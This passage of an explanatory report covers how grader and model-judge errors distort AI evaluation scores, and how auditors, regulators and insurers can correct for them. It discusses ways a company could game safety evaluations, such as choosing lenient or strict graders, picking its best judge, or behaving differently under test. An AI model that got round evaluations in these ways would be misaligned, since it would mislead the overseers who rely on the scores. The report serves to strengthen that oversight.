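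The saving in expert labels has a limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail verdicts on a random sample, a judge can multiply the value of the labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example ρ² is 0.5, so 200 labels are worth at most 400, however many outputs the judge scores. If the model truly succeeded on 90% of tasks, the same judge would have a ρ² of 0.31, and 200 labels would be worth at most about 290.

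More generally, the multiplier can't exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores. This is a serious limit for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when strong models judged a much weaker one. Savings can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to eight.

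Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. Some capable models would fall below both thresholds on preference judgments. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If each side won half the time and the judge's mistakes were split evenly between them, ρ² would be only 0.13.

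Adding more judges may not help much, because judges with correlated errors can amount to only a few independent votes (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026). Evaluators may gain more by choosing carefully where to use expert time. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes having the judge score every output and collecting more human ratings for the kinds of output where the judge predicts those ratings poorly.

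Choosing the expert sample at random protects against bias. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with biased judges and with judges that all failed together on about 8% of cases. The results stayed valid, since a poor judge only increases the number of human labels needed. But a developer can't reuse old labels as freely as with the correction formula, because the average difference between judge and experts usually changes with the model's success rate.

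### The case for discounting

Most of these methods need expert labels, yet Fiedler writes that publishing judge scores without a correction or error bars has become common. The argument for discounting such a score has three premises: graders make mistakes, those mistakes are unmeasured or favour the party making the claim, and the reader bears the loss if the claim is wrong.

There is plenty of evidence that graders make mistakes, but by itself this shows only that a score is uncertain. Mistakes in both directions can cancel out, as they partly did in the catalogue study, where 8 false passes and 16 false fails moved the overall rate by only 4 points.

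The argument depends mostly on the premise about unmeasured or favourable errors. If the claimant has published reliable error rates for the model, the reader should use them to correct the score, and taking off more would count the same errors twice. Without those rates, the reader has reason to suspect a score that its beneficiary chose to publish. For example, if a vendor tries five equally good judges whose scores differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and publishes the highest score, it will be about 3.5 points too high on average, even though no single judge is biased.

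Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, study a similar advantage. A vendor claims that some setting of its system handles at least 90% of cases with an error rate of at most 10%. To refute the claim, an auditor must rule out every permitted setting, because the vendor can switch to another. The setting that looks best on the audit data also tends to look better than it is. The auditor therefore needs a larger sample when the vendor has more settings to choose from.

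Unmeasured errors don't always favour the claimant. Overly strict tests, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, can lower a developer's score for its own model. But when a company publishes a competitor's score next to its own, errors that lower the competitor's score favour the company.

A buyer's losses from relying on a wrong score depend on the contract as well as the score. A buyer who pays only for work that passes the buyer's own inspection has less reason to discount the score than one who pays in advance. Caution makes sense when accepting a false claim would do more harm than rejecting a true one. If both mistakes would be equally harmful, the best estimate is a better guide than a cautious one.

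In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn these premises into a rule for certifying models. They presume a model fails too often until the evidence shows otherwise. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 25%, and a judge catches 90% of failures but flags 20% of acceptable replies. If a model failed at exactly the permitted rate, the judge would flag 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 37.5% of its replies. The rule sets the pass mark below 37.5% to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

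With 10,000 judged replies and 100 expert labels, 25 of them failures, the judge must flag fewer than about 31% of replies, which corresponds to a corrected failure rate of 16%. With 1,000 expert labels in the same proportions, a corrected rate of 22% would be enough. The extra labels shrink the discount from nine points to three, which gives a developer with a sound model a reason to pay for them.

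### Relevance and incentives

One objection to discounting is that graded tasks may be more relevant than checked ones. An employer may care whether a manager would accept an AI's plan for entering a new market, and no software can test that. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess such open-ended work, although it is expensive and another group of evaluators would produce different numbers.

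The objection is right that a checked score shouldn't automatically count for more than a graded one. But the discount for grading error covers only the gap between the grader's verdicts and the true quality of the outputs. The gap between the test and the job has to be judged separately, and it can be larger for a checked score. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests. For the employer, a graded score of 60% on market plans, even with wide error bars, is better evidence than 95% on a checked arithmetic test.

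Another objection is that discounting graded scores rewards developers for testing what is easy to check. If every graded score lost 20%, a developer could improve its published results by replacing reports and legal memos with short questions that have an answer key. This is a good argument against a flat discount. It is weaker against a discount based on missing evidence about the grader's accuracy, because a developer can reduce that discount by measuring the grader's errors instead of changing the task.

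That measurement is still more practical for easy tasks. At GDPval's pace of more than an hour per comparison, 200 expert labels would take over 200 hours. A large developer can pay for that much expert time to check an important claim, but a small one may not be able to. Sharing labelled samples would reduce the work, but error rates would still differ between models.

### When experts legitimately differ

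The correction assumes that each output is either good or bad. Lee and colleagues say so explicitly, and assume that people either agree on the label or have settled their disagreement by an agreed procedure. This may be reasonable for factual claims but less so for design, strategy or writing style. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* cites research showing that differences between human labels aren't always noise.

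Suppose two experienced editors apply their standards consistently, but one would publish 45% of an AI's articles and the other 70%. Whichever editor an evaluator treats as correct, the other will seem to make many errors, either false fails by the first or false passes by the second. No formula can determine which standard is right, so the evaluator should report the range of 45% to 70% and describe each standard. A publisher can then use the figure from the editor whose standards are closest to its own.

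### Which way to be cautious

A range is also useful when a right answer exists but the grader's error rates are uncertain. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault detection in industrial machines, corrects its results with a range of false-positive rates and uses a higher range for groups with more hard cases. Suppose an AI scores 60%, and the grader passes 85% to 95% of good work and 10% to 30% of bad work. The corrected score is then between (60 − 30) ÷ (95 − 30), or 46%, and (60 − 10) ÷ (85 − 10), or 67%.

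A buyer assessing a seller's claim should plan for the 46%, because overestimating the product is the worse mistake. A regulator assessing a dangerous ability, such as helping a user attack a computer network, should plan for the 67%, because the greater risk is underestimating the model.

False fails matter most in tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer must restrict any model that produces workable attack plans on more than 20% of attempts, and expert graders pass 15% of one model's plans. If the graders recognise only 60% of workable plans and never pass a bad one, the true rate is 15% ÷ 0.6, or 25%, which is over the limit.

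A low score may also reflect weak effort by the testers, which correcting for grading error cannot fix. A model that fails a test of dangerous ability when given poor tools and simple instructions could succeed for a determined user with better ones. Testers need to do more testing, with greater effort. Until they do, the regulator should adjust the score for false passes and treat the result as a lower limit on what the model can do.

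Marking scores up has drawbacks too, since a regulator who always assumes the worst will restrict some useful and harmless models. Under Feng and colleagues' approach, the regulator can limit this problem by presuming that a model exceeds the permitted level of ability and letting better evidence overturn the presumption. As with the seller's claim, more expert labels would narrow the margin the developer has to clear.

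The same score can need lowering for one use and raising for another. If a model scores 60% at finding security flaws and its grader has the error rates above, a company buying it to protect its own software should count on 46%. A government agency deciding whether attackers could misuse the model should prepare for at least 67%.

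## What auditors and regulators can ask for

To correct a graded score, an auditor needs the grader's error rates, or at least the original outputs and experts to regrade them. Published reports often leave out the error rates and outputs, so an auditor or regulator has to ask for them. Current rules on AI audits deal mostly with who does the auditing, and leave auditors to decide what evidence about grading to request.

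### Outside auditors in current rules

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a board committee receives reports from everyone involved.

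In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord asks auditors to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which they can be even if a score is wrong. Suppose a company's rule is to add safeguards once a model succeeds in 20% of attempts at a dangerous task. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test, recorded 15% and followed its rule without checking whether the graders had missed any successes. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the accord closely, mentions no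 requirement to validate graders and no distinction between externally checked and graded results.

As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but is right about the missing definitions.

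The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers evaluation methods in more detail. For the most capable models, it calls for evaluations that are valid both within the test and outside it, and that others can reproduce. A developer whose model judge had never been compared with experts would struggle to show that its evaluations meet any of these criteria. However, the criteria are general principles that apply equally to a proof checker and a panel of graders.

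California has focused on creating a profession of auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that new laws set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the verification framework as voluntary. A newer bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

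The accord, the EU code and these accounts of California's measures include no fixed discount for graded scores. That matters little, because the right correction depends on the grader's error rates and on the score itself. Requiring companies to disclose the evidence behind a score would be more useful.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes such a rule for the reports that developers publish with new models. The first version covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, which the researchers revised after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets in full, half a point for each it meets partially, and nothing otherwise.

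Nine of the criteria concern how evaluators built and graded the test. Two of these cover the number of questions and the format of the answers, and the table shows the other seven.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or rubric | Who wrote it, with their qualifications and affiliation | Whether anyone checked it |
| Human graders | Their qualifications and any affiliation | How many there were and how the evaluators recruited them |
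| Human grading process | The instructions, and whether graders worked blind | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement between human graders | Whether it was high | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa |
| Model judge | The underlying model | Any changes to that model |
| Model grading process | The rubric and instructions | An example prompt, and whether the score combines several runs |
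| Validation of the judge | Whether anyone compared it with experts or another judge | A measure of agreement, and how much of the test it covers |

The last six rows don't apply to multiple-choice tests, so STREAM comes close to distinguishing checked from graded results. It also asks developers to disclose changes that move a test between these two groups. For its o3 report, for example, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a laboratory benchmark, with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Open-ended answers usually need a grader.

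STREAM assesses only how well a test is reported. A report can meet every criterion and still describe a badly flawed test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. A developer that never validated its model judge can get full credit on the validation criterion by briefly explaining why.

An auditor will also need more detail than STREAM's own example answers contain. In one of them, three microbiologists grade a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades have an average Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the judge's. Spearman correlation compares only the order in which graders rank the responses, so it would be the same if the judge had given every response two points too many. An auditor should also ask for the average difference between the judge's grades and the experts', or for the full two-by-two table if the verdicts are pass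 or fail.

In another model answer, three graders mark each response without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They discuss the 23% of questions on which their scores differ, and the evaluators drop the 7% of responses on which the graders still can't agree. If 60% of the remaining responses passed, the pass rate over all responses could be from 55.8% to 62.8%. Readers can calculate this range only because the report includes the 7% figure.

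Other STREAM criteria concern the conclusions a developer draws. The report should state which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer set those thresholds before the test. It should also state which version of the model the evaluators tested and which safeguards were active, since refusals can lower a score.

### How much an auditor can repeat

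Even when a report meets all of STREAM's criteria, readers have to trust the company's account of what it did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how far an audit depends on that trust. The paper defines the levels by access and confidence, so the last column of the table is an inference about what an auditor could repeat at each level.

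| Level | Description | What an auditor could probably repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice. The auditor relies more on information from the company and mainly assesses one system. | Tests on the system that the company supplies, and the scoring of outputs that it hands over |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company. | The scoring of outputs from internal records, including unpublished runs |
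| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted. Not yet feasible. | The same, with more independent evidence that the records are complete |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out materially significant deception. Not yet feasible. | The evaluation from start to finish, without taking the company's word for which model it tested |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 for the leading companies soon. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI and so have an interest in more auditing.

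AAL-1 access can be enough to confirm a checked result. If a company supplies a proof and its formal statement, an auditor can run the proof checker without seeing anything else. A success rate is harder to confirm because the company may have left out failed attempts, and the auditor needs AAL-2 access to look for them.

A graded result still rests on the graders' judgment, however much access an auditor has. At AAL-4, an auditor could be sure that three experts passed 70% of a model's reports and that nobody had altered their verdicts, but the experts could still have missed the same errors. The levels measure how well an audit guards against deception by the company, so an honest company with a poor grader would pass all four unless the auditor also tested the grader.

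Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. For a graded score, the conditions should include the judge's model, prompt and settings.

### Matching the claim to the test

Stanford researchers have proposed three questions that policymakers can ask about any AI claim: what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. A result checked against an external reference can still fail on the third question. For instance, a vendor might show that its agent's code passes every unit test and then claim that the agent can replace a programmer.

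NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes a system's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose a system answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly every time. Its accuracy on those 100 questions is exactly 80%, but the estimate of its accuracy on new questions of the same kind has a 95% margin of error of about ±8 points. Adding questions will narrow that margin, but running the same test again won't.

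The statistical models in the report also take account of how hard each question is. A simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d,

where p is the chance that a system answers a question correctly, a is the system's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. A regulator can use such a model to compare vendors that tested on partly different questions, as long as some of the questions overlap.

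However, this equation assumes every verdict is correct. If a lenient judge passes bad answers to certain questions, the model will underestimate how hard those questions are. An auditor therefore has to check the grading before relying on the statistics.

### What to request

The requests depend on how the result was scored.

| Scoring rule | What to ask for | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine check or measured event | The outputs, the checking software or laboratory method, and the number of attempts | Rerun the check, or repeat part of the experiment |
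| Answer key matched by software | The outputs, the scoring program and access to the key | Rescore everything, then work out a random sample of the answers again |
| Answer key applied by a model | The same, plus the judge's prompt, settings and logs | Audit a sample of the key, and have experts regrade a sample of outputs blind |
| Rubric or overall judgment | The outputs, the instructions and each grader's separate verdicts | Have new experts regrade a sample blind, and plant known good and bad work |

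The auditor should choose the samples at random from both passes and failures, and tell the company which items are in them only after receiving all the outputs. If 60 randomly chosen entries in an answer key are all correct, the key's overall error rate is probably below 5%.

In a blind regrade, the new graders don't know the original verdict. They also shouldn't know whether a person or an AI produced the work, as far as the auditor can hide it.

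An auditor can plant outputs of known quality among the ordinary ones and see how the grader, human or model, scores them. The result is likely to make the grader look better than it is, as it did with the planted spreadsheet errors. Planting is most useful for finding which kinds of error a grader misses, because the auditor can vary one thing at a time.

For every class of result, the auditor should also ask for earlier runs and discarded versions of the scoring method. Without them, the auditor can't tell whether the company published a typical score or its best one.

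### A vendor report from start to finish

Suppose a county is considering buying an AI agent that calculates building permit fees and reviews plans for new houses. The vendor reports that the agent calculated 97% of fees correctly on 400 past applications, that 84% of its 300 written plan reviews were of "expert quality", and that overall it "performs as well as an experienced plan reviewer". The county hires an auditor before signing.

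The auditor starts with the Stanford questions. The fee claim matches its test, because software compared each fee with an answer key. The claim about plan reviews rests on a model judge with a rubric, so whether it holds depends on the judge. The third claim doesn't match any test, because nobody scored a human reviewer on the same plans. The auditor asks the vendor to run that comparison or withdraw the claim, and the vendor withdraws it.

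Next, the auditor reruns the fee comparison and gets the vendor's figure, 388 correct out of 400. She then recalculates 100 randomly chosen fees from the county's published schedule and finds five errors in the answer key. All five are for applications dated after 1 July, when the fees changed. Because the errors have a common cause, she checks every application after that date and finds 18 wrong entries.

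On 14 of the 18, the agent gave the same outdated fee as the answer key, because the vendor had used the old schedule for both. On three, it gave the correct new fee and was marked wrong. On the last one, it was wrong under both schedules. The corrected total is 388 − 14 + 3 = 377, or 94.3%. For future applications of the same kind, the margin of error is about ±2.3 points.

For the plan reviews, the auditor asks the questions in STREAM. The vendor names the model it uses as a judge and reports that experts agreed with 96% of its verdicts. When she asks how the experts worked, she learns they saw each verdict before deciding whether they agreed. The vendor's records also show three earlier versions of the judge's prompt, the first of which gave a score of 73%. The later versions may have been better, or the vendor may have kept changing the prompt until the score looked good.

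The auditor therefore has two licensed plan reviewers independently regrade a random 100 of the 300 reviews without seeing the judge's verdicts. They disagree on 12 (kappa = 0.71), and a third reviewer settles those 12. The final verdicts compare with the judge's as follows.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 68 | 16 | 84 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

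The judge passed more than half of the 29 reviews that the experts failed. The best estimate of the pass rate is now the experts' 71%, plus or minus about 9 points.

To find out what the judge misses, the auditor gives it 20 sound reviews and 20 copies with one serious fault each. The judge passes 19 of the sound reviews and 9 of the faulty ones. In all nine, the agent's review fails to mention a violation, such as a bedroom window too small to escape through. The judge is good at spotting false statements, but it can't detect these omissions because it has no list of the violations in each plan. The vendor can fix this by giving the judge that list, but the auditor would then have to measure its errors again.

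The auditor's report states that the agent calculated 94.3% of fees correctly and that experts would accept about 71% of its reviews of house plans. The tests included no shops or schools, so they provide little evidence about larger buildings. For planning, the county should use the lower end of the range for plan reviews, 62%. At that rate, staff might have to redo 38 of every 100 reviews. The county could sensibly buy the fee calculator once the vendor has updated the fee schedule, and leave the plan reviews to its staff.

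### Cost and secrecy

If each plan review takes half an hour to grade, the blind regrading in this example takes about 106 hours of expert time. Recalculating 100 fees at five minutes each adds about eight hours. That much work is reasonable for a system that will handle thousands of applications, but it could cost more than a small contract is worth. Desai worries that expensive audits would shut out smaller developers and argues that the expectations should match the risks.

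Auditors can start with the requests that take little effort. A developer can answer many of STREAM's questions in a few sentences, and rerunning a software check may take only minutes. Auditors can then save expert time for the graded claims on which a decision depends. In the example, the auditor did not need to test the claim about experienced reviewers, because asking for the evidence was enough to eliminate it.

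Secrecy is a harder problem for tests of dangerous abilities because their questions and answers could help someone build a weapon. STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which METR gets access similar to an employee's and publishes the results of its risk assessments.

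This protects the material, but the public must rely on the few people who have seen it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will provide meaningful oversight. As a safeguard, a second organisation can regrade the same sample without seeing the first one's verdicts. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ.

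Planting known-good work is also dangerous here, because the auditor would have to write a weapon-making plan that works. Instructions for harmless laboratory procedures of similar difficulty are a safer substitute. The judge's error rates may differ somewhat between these instructions and the real questions, so the auditor should treat the results as approximate.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

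A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, which matters more for graded results than for checked ones. If an auditor misreports the result of a proof check, anyone with the files can expose the mistake. In the county's case, one of the two plan reviewers passed 74 reviews and the other passed 68. An auditor who wanted to please the vendor could have hired only the first reviewer, and nobody could have shown that the result was wrong.

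Under the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, an auditor can't accept payment that depends on its findings, be owned by an AI company, or have other significant business with one. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. For graded results, the auditor could draw graders at random from a pool that the company doesn't control and publish each grader's vote.

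OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible but argues that they have less access than the company's chief executive had promised.

People may distrust a grader's judgment even when the grader is financially independent. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. Such critics can still rerun a checked result. For a graded result, the best answer is to publish as many outputs and verdicts as possible so that critics can have their own experts regrade them.

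### Thresholds that invite gaming

Requiring a minimum level of agreement between graders would give companies a reason to make grading look easier than it is. The simplest way is to drop the disputed answers. In the county's case, removing the 12 reviews on which the two experts disagreed would raise their kappa from 0.71 to 1 without making either expert more accurate. A company could also fill the test with obvious successes and failures. A regulator should therefore ask for all the verdicts and a list of every excluded item, without setting a pass mark for agreement.

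Companies have the opposite incentive when a limit applies to a dangerous ability, because they gain from a low score. One of STREAM's sample answers treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level ability to fix problems in laboratory work. That example uses multiple-choice questions, but a company could stay under a similar limit on a graded test by using a strict grader. If the grader wrongly failed 15% of good answers and never passed a bad one, a model with a true score of 70% would get 59.5%.

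Setting the limit before the test doesn't prevent this, because the company may still control the grading. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors define the measures and criteria, and protecting those criteria from gaming. For instance, an auditor could choose the graders and keep part of the test hidden until the company has submitted its final model.

Results checked against an external reference need some of the same protection. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. The instruments measured emissions objectively, but the cars behaved differently during the tests than on the road. An auditor of an AI system should run some checks on the version customers use, at times the company doesn't know in advance.

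## How insurers can use checked and graded results

Insurers can use test results to set the price and terms of a policy and to decide whether it covers a loss. Coverage decisions need stronger evidence because the insurer and the customer want opposite outcomes. Checked results suit these decisions well because both sides can rerun the check.

An insurer can use a noisy graded score to set premiums if it knows roughly how wrong the score could be. Suppose an AI support agent answers 100,000 questions a year, graders put its error rate at 3%, and a wrong answer costs $20 on average, so the expected loss is $60,000 a year. If the true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 4%, the loss could be $40,000 to $80,000, and the insurer can add a margin to the premium. Across 100 such policies, the premiums that are too high will roughly offset those that are too low.

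Mistakes in the measured error rates won't offset each other if the same faulty judge scored every agent. If the judge misses a quarter of all errors and never raises a false alarm, a measured error rate of 3% means a true rate of 4%. All 100 premiums are then too low, because expected claims are $8 million instead of $6 million. In its *Response to Consultation*, sent to an international financial regulator in July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them, warns that relying on a few testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence".

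### What current policies and standards measure

| Product or standard | What it measures | Who measures it | Are graders involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | Accuracy against a target in the policy | The parties, from data on real outcomes | Not if outcomes are on record, but possibly for generated text |
| Armilla's liability cover | A fall from the system's initial performance | Armilla before the sale, the insurer after a loss | Probably, for chatbot answers |
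| AIUC-1 | Whether safeguards exist and how the agent behaves in tests | Outside auditors for safeguards, AIUC for tests | Someone has to judge hallucinations and harmful replies |
| Standard AI exclusions | Whether harm arose from generative AI | The insurer, or a court if the customer disputes it | No test score is involved |

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold aiSure insurance since 2018. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* describes a version offered with the Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic, which covers up to €15 million. An AI provider promises its customer a level of accuracy, and the policy pays if the model falls short. A provider might promise to value properties within 10% of their final sale price, or to catch 98% of fraudulent transactions.

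The sale price is a good external reference, but fraud is harder to count because some of it is never discovered. If a bank knows of 1,000 fraudulent transactions and the model caught 985, the rate is 98.5% and the policy doesn't pay. If another 20 went undiscovered, the true rate would be 96.6%. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an example policy that avoids this problem by paying for each fraud the model fails to catch. The two sides then have to agree only on whether a particular transaction was fraudulent.

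Munich Re bases the premium on the model's past performance and how stable that performance has been. Past performance predicts future performance poorly if conditions change. Slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish a change in the inputs a model receives from a change in the right answer to the same input, as when a county raises its permit fees.

Generated text is harder to insure because judging its quality is subjective, as Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges. The company therefore wants each policy to specify a single task, a clear definition of a hallucination, and a measure with a threshold. It accepts human feedback as test data "with proper scrutiny", so whether a policy pays out can depend on graders' judgments. If a product relies on another company's model and that model gets worse, Munich Re may change the threshold or the fee,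 or pause the cover. Buyers should check for a pause clause, because it could stop their cover just when errors become more likely.

Armilla sells cover underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London, including Chaucer. According to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, the cover pays out only if the insurer judges that the system has fallen below initial expectations, for example from 95% correct answers to 85%, so a single mistake isn't enough.

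An imperfect grader can estimate a fall in accuracy better than it estimates accuracy itself. Suppose a judge catches every error but also flags 3% of correct answers. If a chatbot's true error rate rises from 5% to 15%, the judge would report a rise from 7.9% to 17.6%. Both figures are too high, but the increase of 9.7 points is close to the true 10. If a stricter judge replaces the first one between the two measurements, an unchanged chatbot could seem worse. The parties should keep the original answers so that they can grade both sets with the same judge.

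### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC-1 is meant to help insurers set prices. Fortune (2025) reports that Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, compares the standard to airbags and anti-lock brakes, which earn drivers better rates. Outside auditors assess whether an AI agent has the required safeguards, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, describes thousands of simulations with pass and fail rates for each category of risk.

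Some of these tests can produce checked results. In one of AIUC's examples, a tester tries to make an agent issue an unauthorised refund, and the payment log shows whether it did. Tests for "angry responses", deception and hallucinations usually need someone to judge the reply. The July 2026 text requires qualified third parties to test for hallucinations at least every three months, but it sets no minimum accuracy for the graders. An insurer that uses the certificate for pricing should therefore ask for the graders' error rates as well as the pass rates.

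The certificate also applies only to the system that AIUC tested. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools. AIUC tells financial firms that a certificate doesn't show that an agent is properly set up in their own business.

### Policies that exclude AI

Many insurers are instead moving to exclude AI risks. The Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wordings for American insurers. Its form CG 35 08, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a broader form, CG 40 47, which also excludes personal and advertising injury. Insurers can choose whether to add it to a policy. It may apply even when AI was only one of several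 causes, according to *What construction companies should know*, by the broker Gallagher.

Wording like this excludes an agent regardless of its accuracy, even if it has a perfect record on every checked test. The dispute is about whether AI was involved, so the useful evidence is a log of what the system did. AIUC recommends relying on such logs instead of the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took.

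*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. Some insurers may not use the exclusions. AIG, for instance, said it had no current plans to do so.

Older policies may cover AI without mentioning it, which insurers call "silent AI". Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public materials named it, but warn that the actual policy may differ, so a buyer should look for the definition of an error in the contract rather than on the product page.

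### A payment trigger with a faulty judge

Suppose a policy pays $1 million if a support agent's error rate exceeds 5% in a month. The agent gives 10,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, so its true error rate is 3%. A model judge catches all 300 but also flags 3% of the 9,700 correct answers, or 291. It reports 591 errors, a rate of 5.9%, and the insurer pays $1 million that it doesn't owe.

One remedy is to correct the trigger for the judge's false alarms, using the correction formula for graded scores. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, the judge would flag

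0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 7.85%

of the answers. The policy should therefore pay only when the judge flags more than 7.85%. At 5.9%, it wouldn't pay.

The parties have to measure the judge's false-alarm rate before the policy starts. If experts checked 500 good answers and the judge had flagged 15 of them, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 3%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The agent's corrected error rate would then be between 1.5% and 4.5%, still below the trigger. A month with a corrected rate of 4.8% would be much harder to settle, because the true rate could be on either side of the trigger.

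The corrected trigger also assumes that the judge catches every real error. If it missed 10% of them, it wouldn't flag 7.85% of answers until the true error rate reached about 5.6%, so the insurer wouldn't pay the customer for some months that should have qualified.

The other remedy is to have experts review a random sample of the flagged answers. They review 200 of the 591 and find that 102 (51%) are wrong. The estimated error rate is therefore 0.51 × 5.91%, or 3.0%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Reviewing 200 answers drawn from the whole month would have given a margin of about 2.4 points, too wide to rule out a rate above 5%.

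The experts also review 300 answers the judge didn't flag, to look for errors it missed. If they find none, the judge probably missed errors in no more than 1% of the unflagged answers, which would add at most 0.9 points and leave the total below 5%. At three minutes an answer, the whole review takes 25 hours, which is reasonable when $1 million is at stake.

The experts should grade a mix of flagged and unflagged answers without knowing which were flagged. Each side could choose one expert, and the two sides could agree on a third to settle disagreements. The policy should define an error narrowly, for example as an answer that contradicts the company's published refund rules. The experts then compare each answer with a fixed document, which leaves them less to disagree about.

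A sliding payment would make small measurement errors less costly. If the policy paid $200,000 for each percentage point above 5%, the insurer would have paid about $180,000 on the uncorrected score of 5.9%, instead of $1 million.

### What claims can add

Insurance claims come from outside the test, so insurers can use them to check whether test scores predict real losses. If certified agents produce as many claims as uncertified ones doing the same work, the certificate shouldn't lower the premium. If two agents have the same graded score but one leads to three times as many claims, the grader may be missing costly errors.

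Claims are also an incomplete record of AI errors, because customers don't complain about wrong answers they never notice, and losses too small for the policy to cover may never reach the insurer. Like code merges, claims combine a checked fact with a graded one. An outsider can confirm that an insurer paid, but someone still has to decide whether the AI caused the loss.

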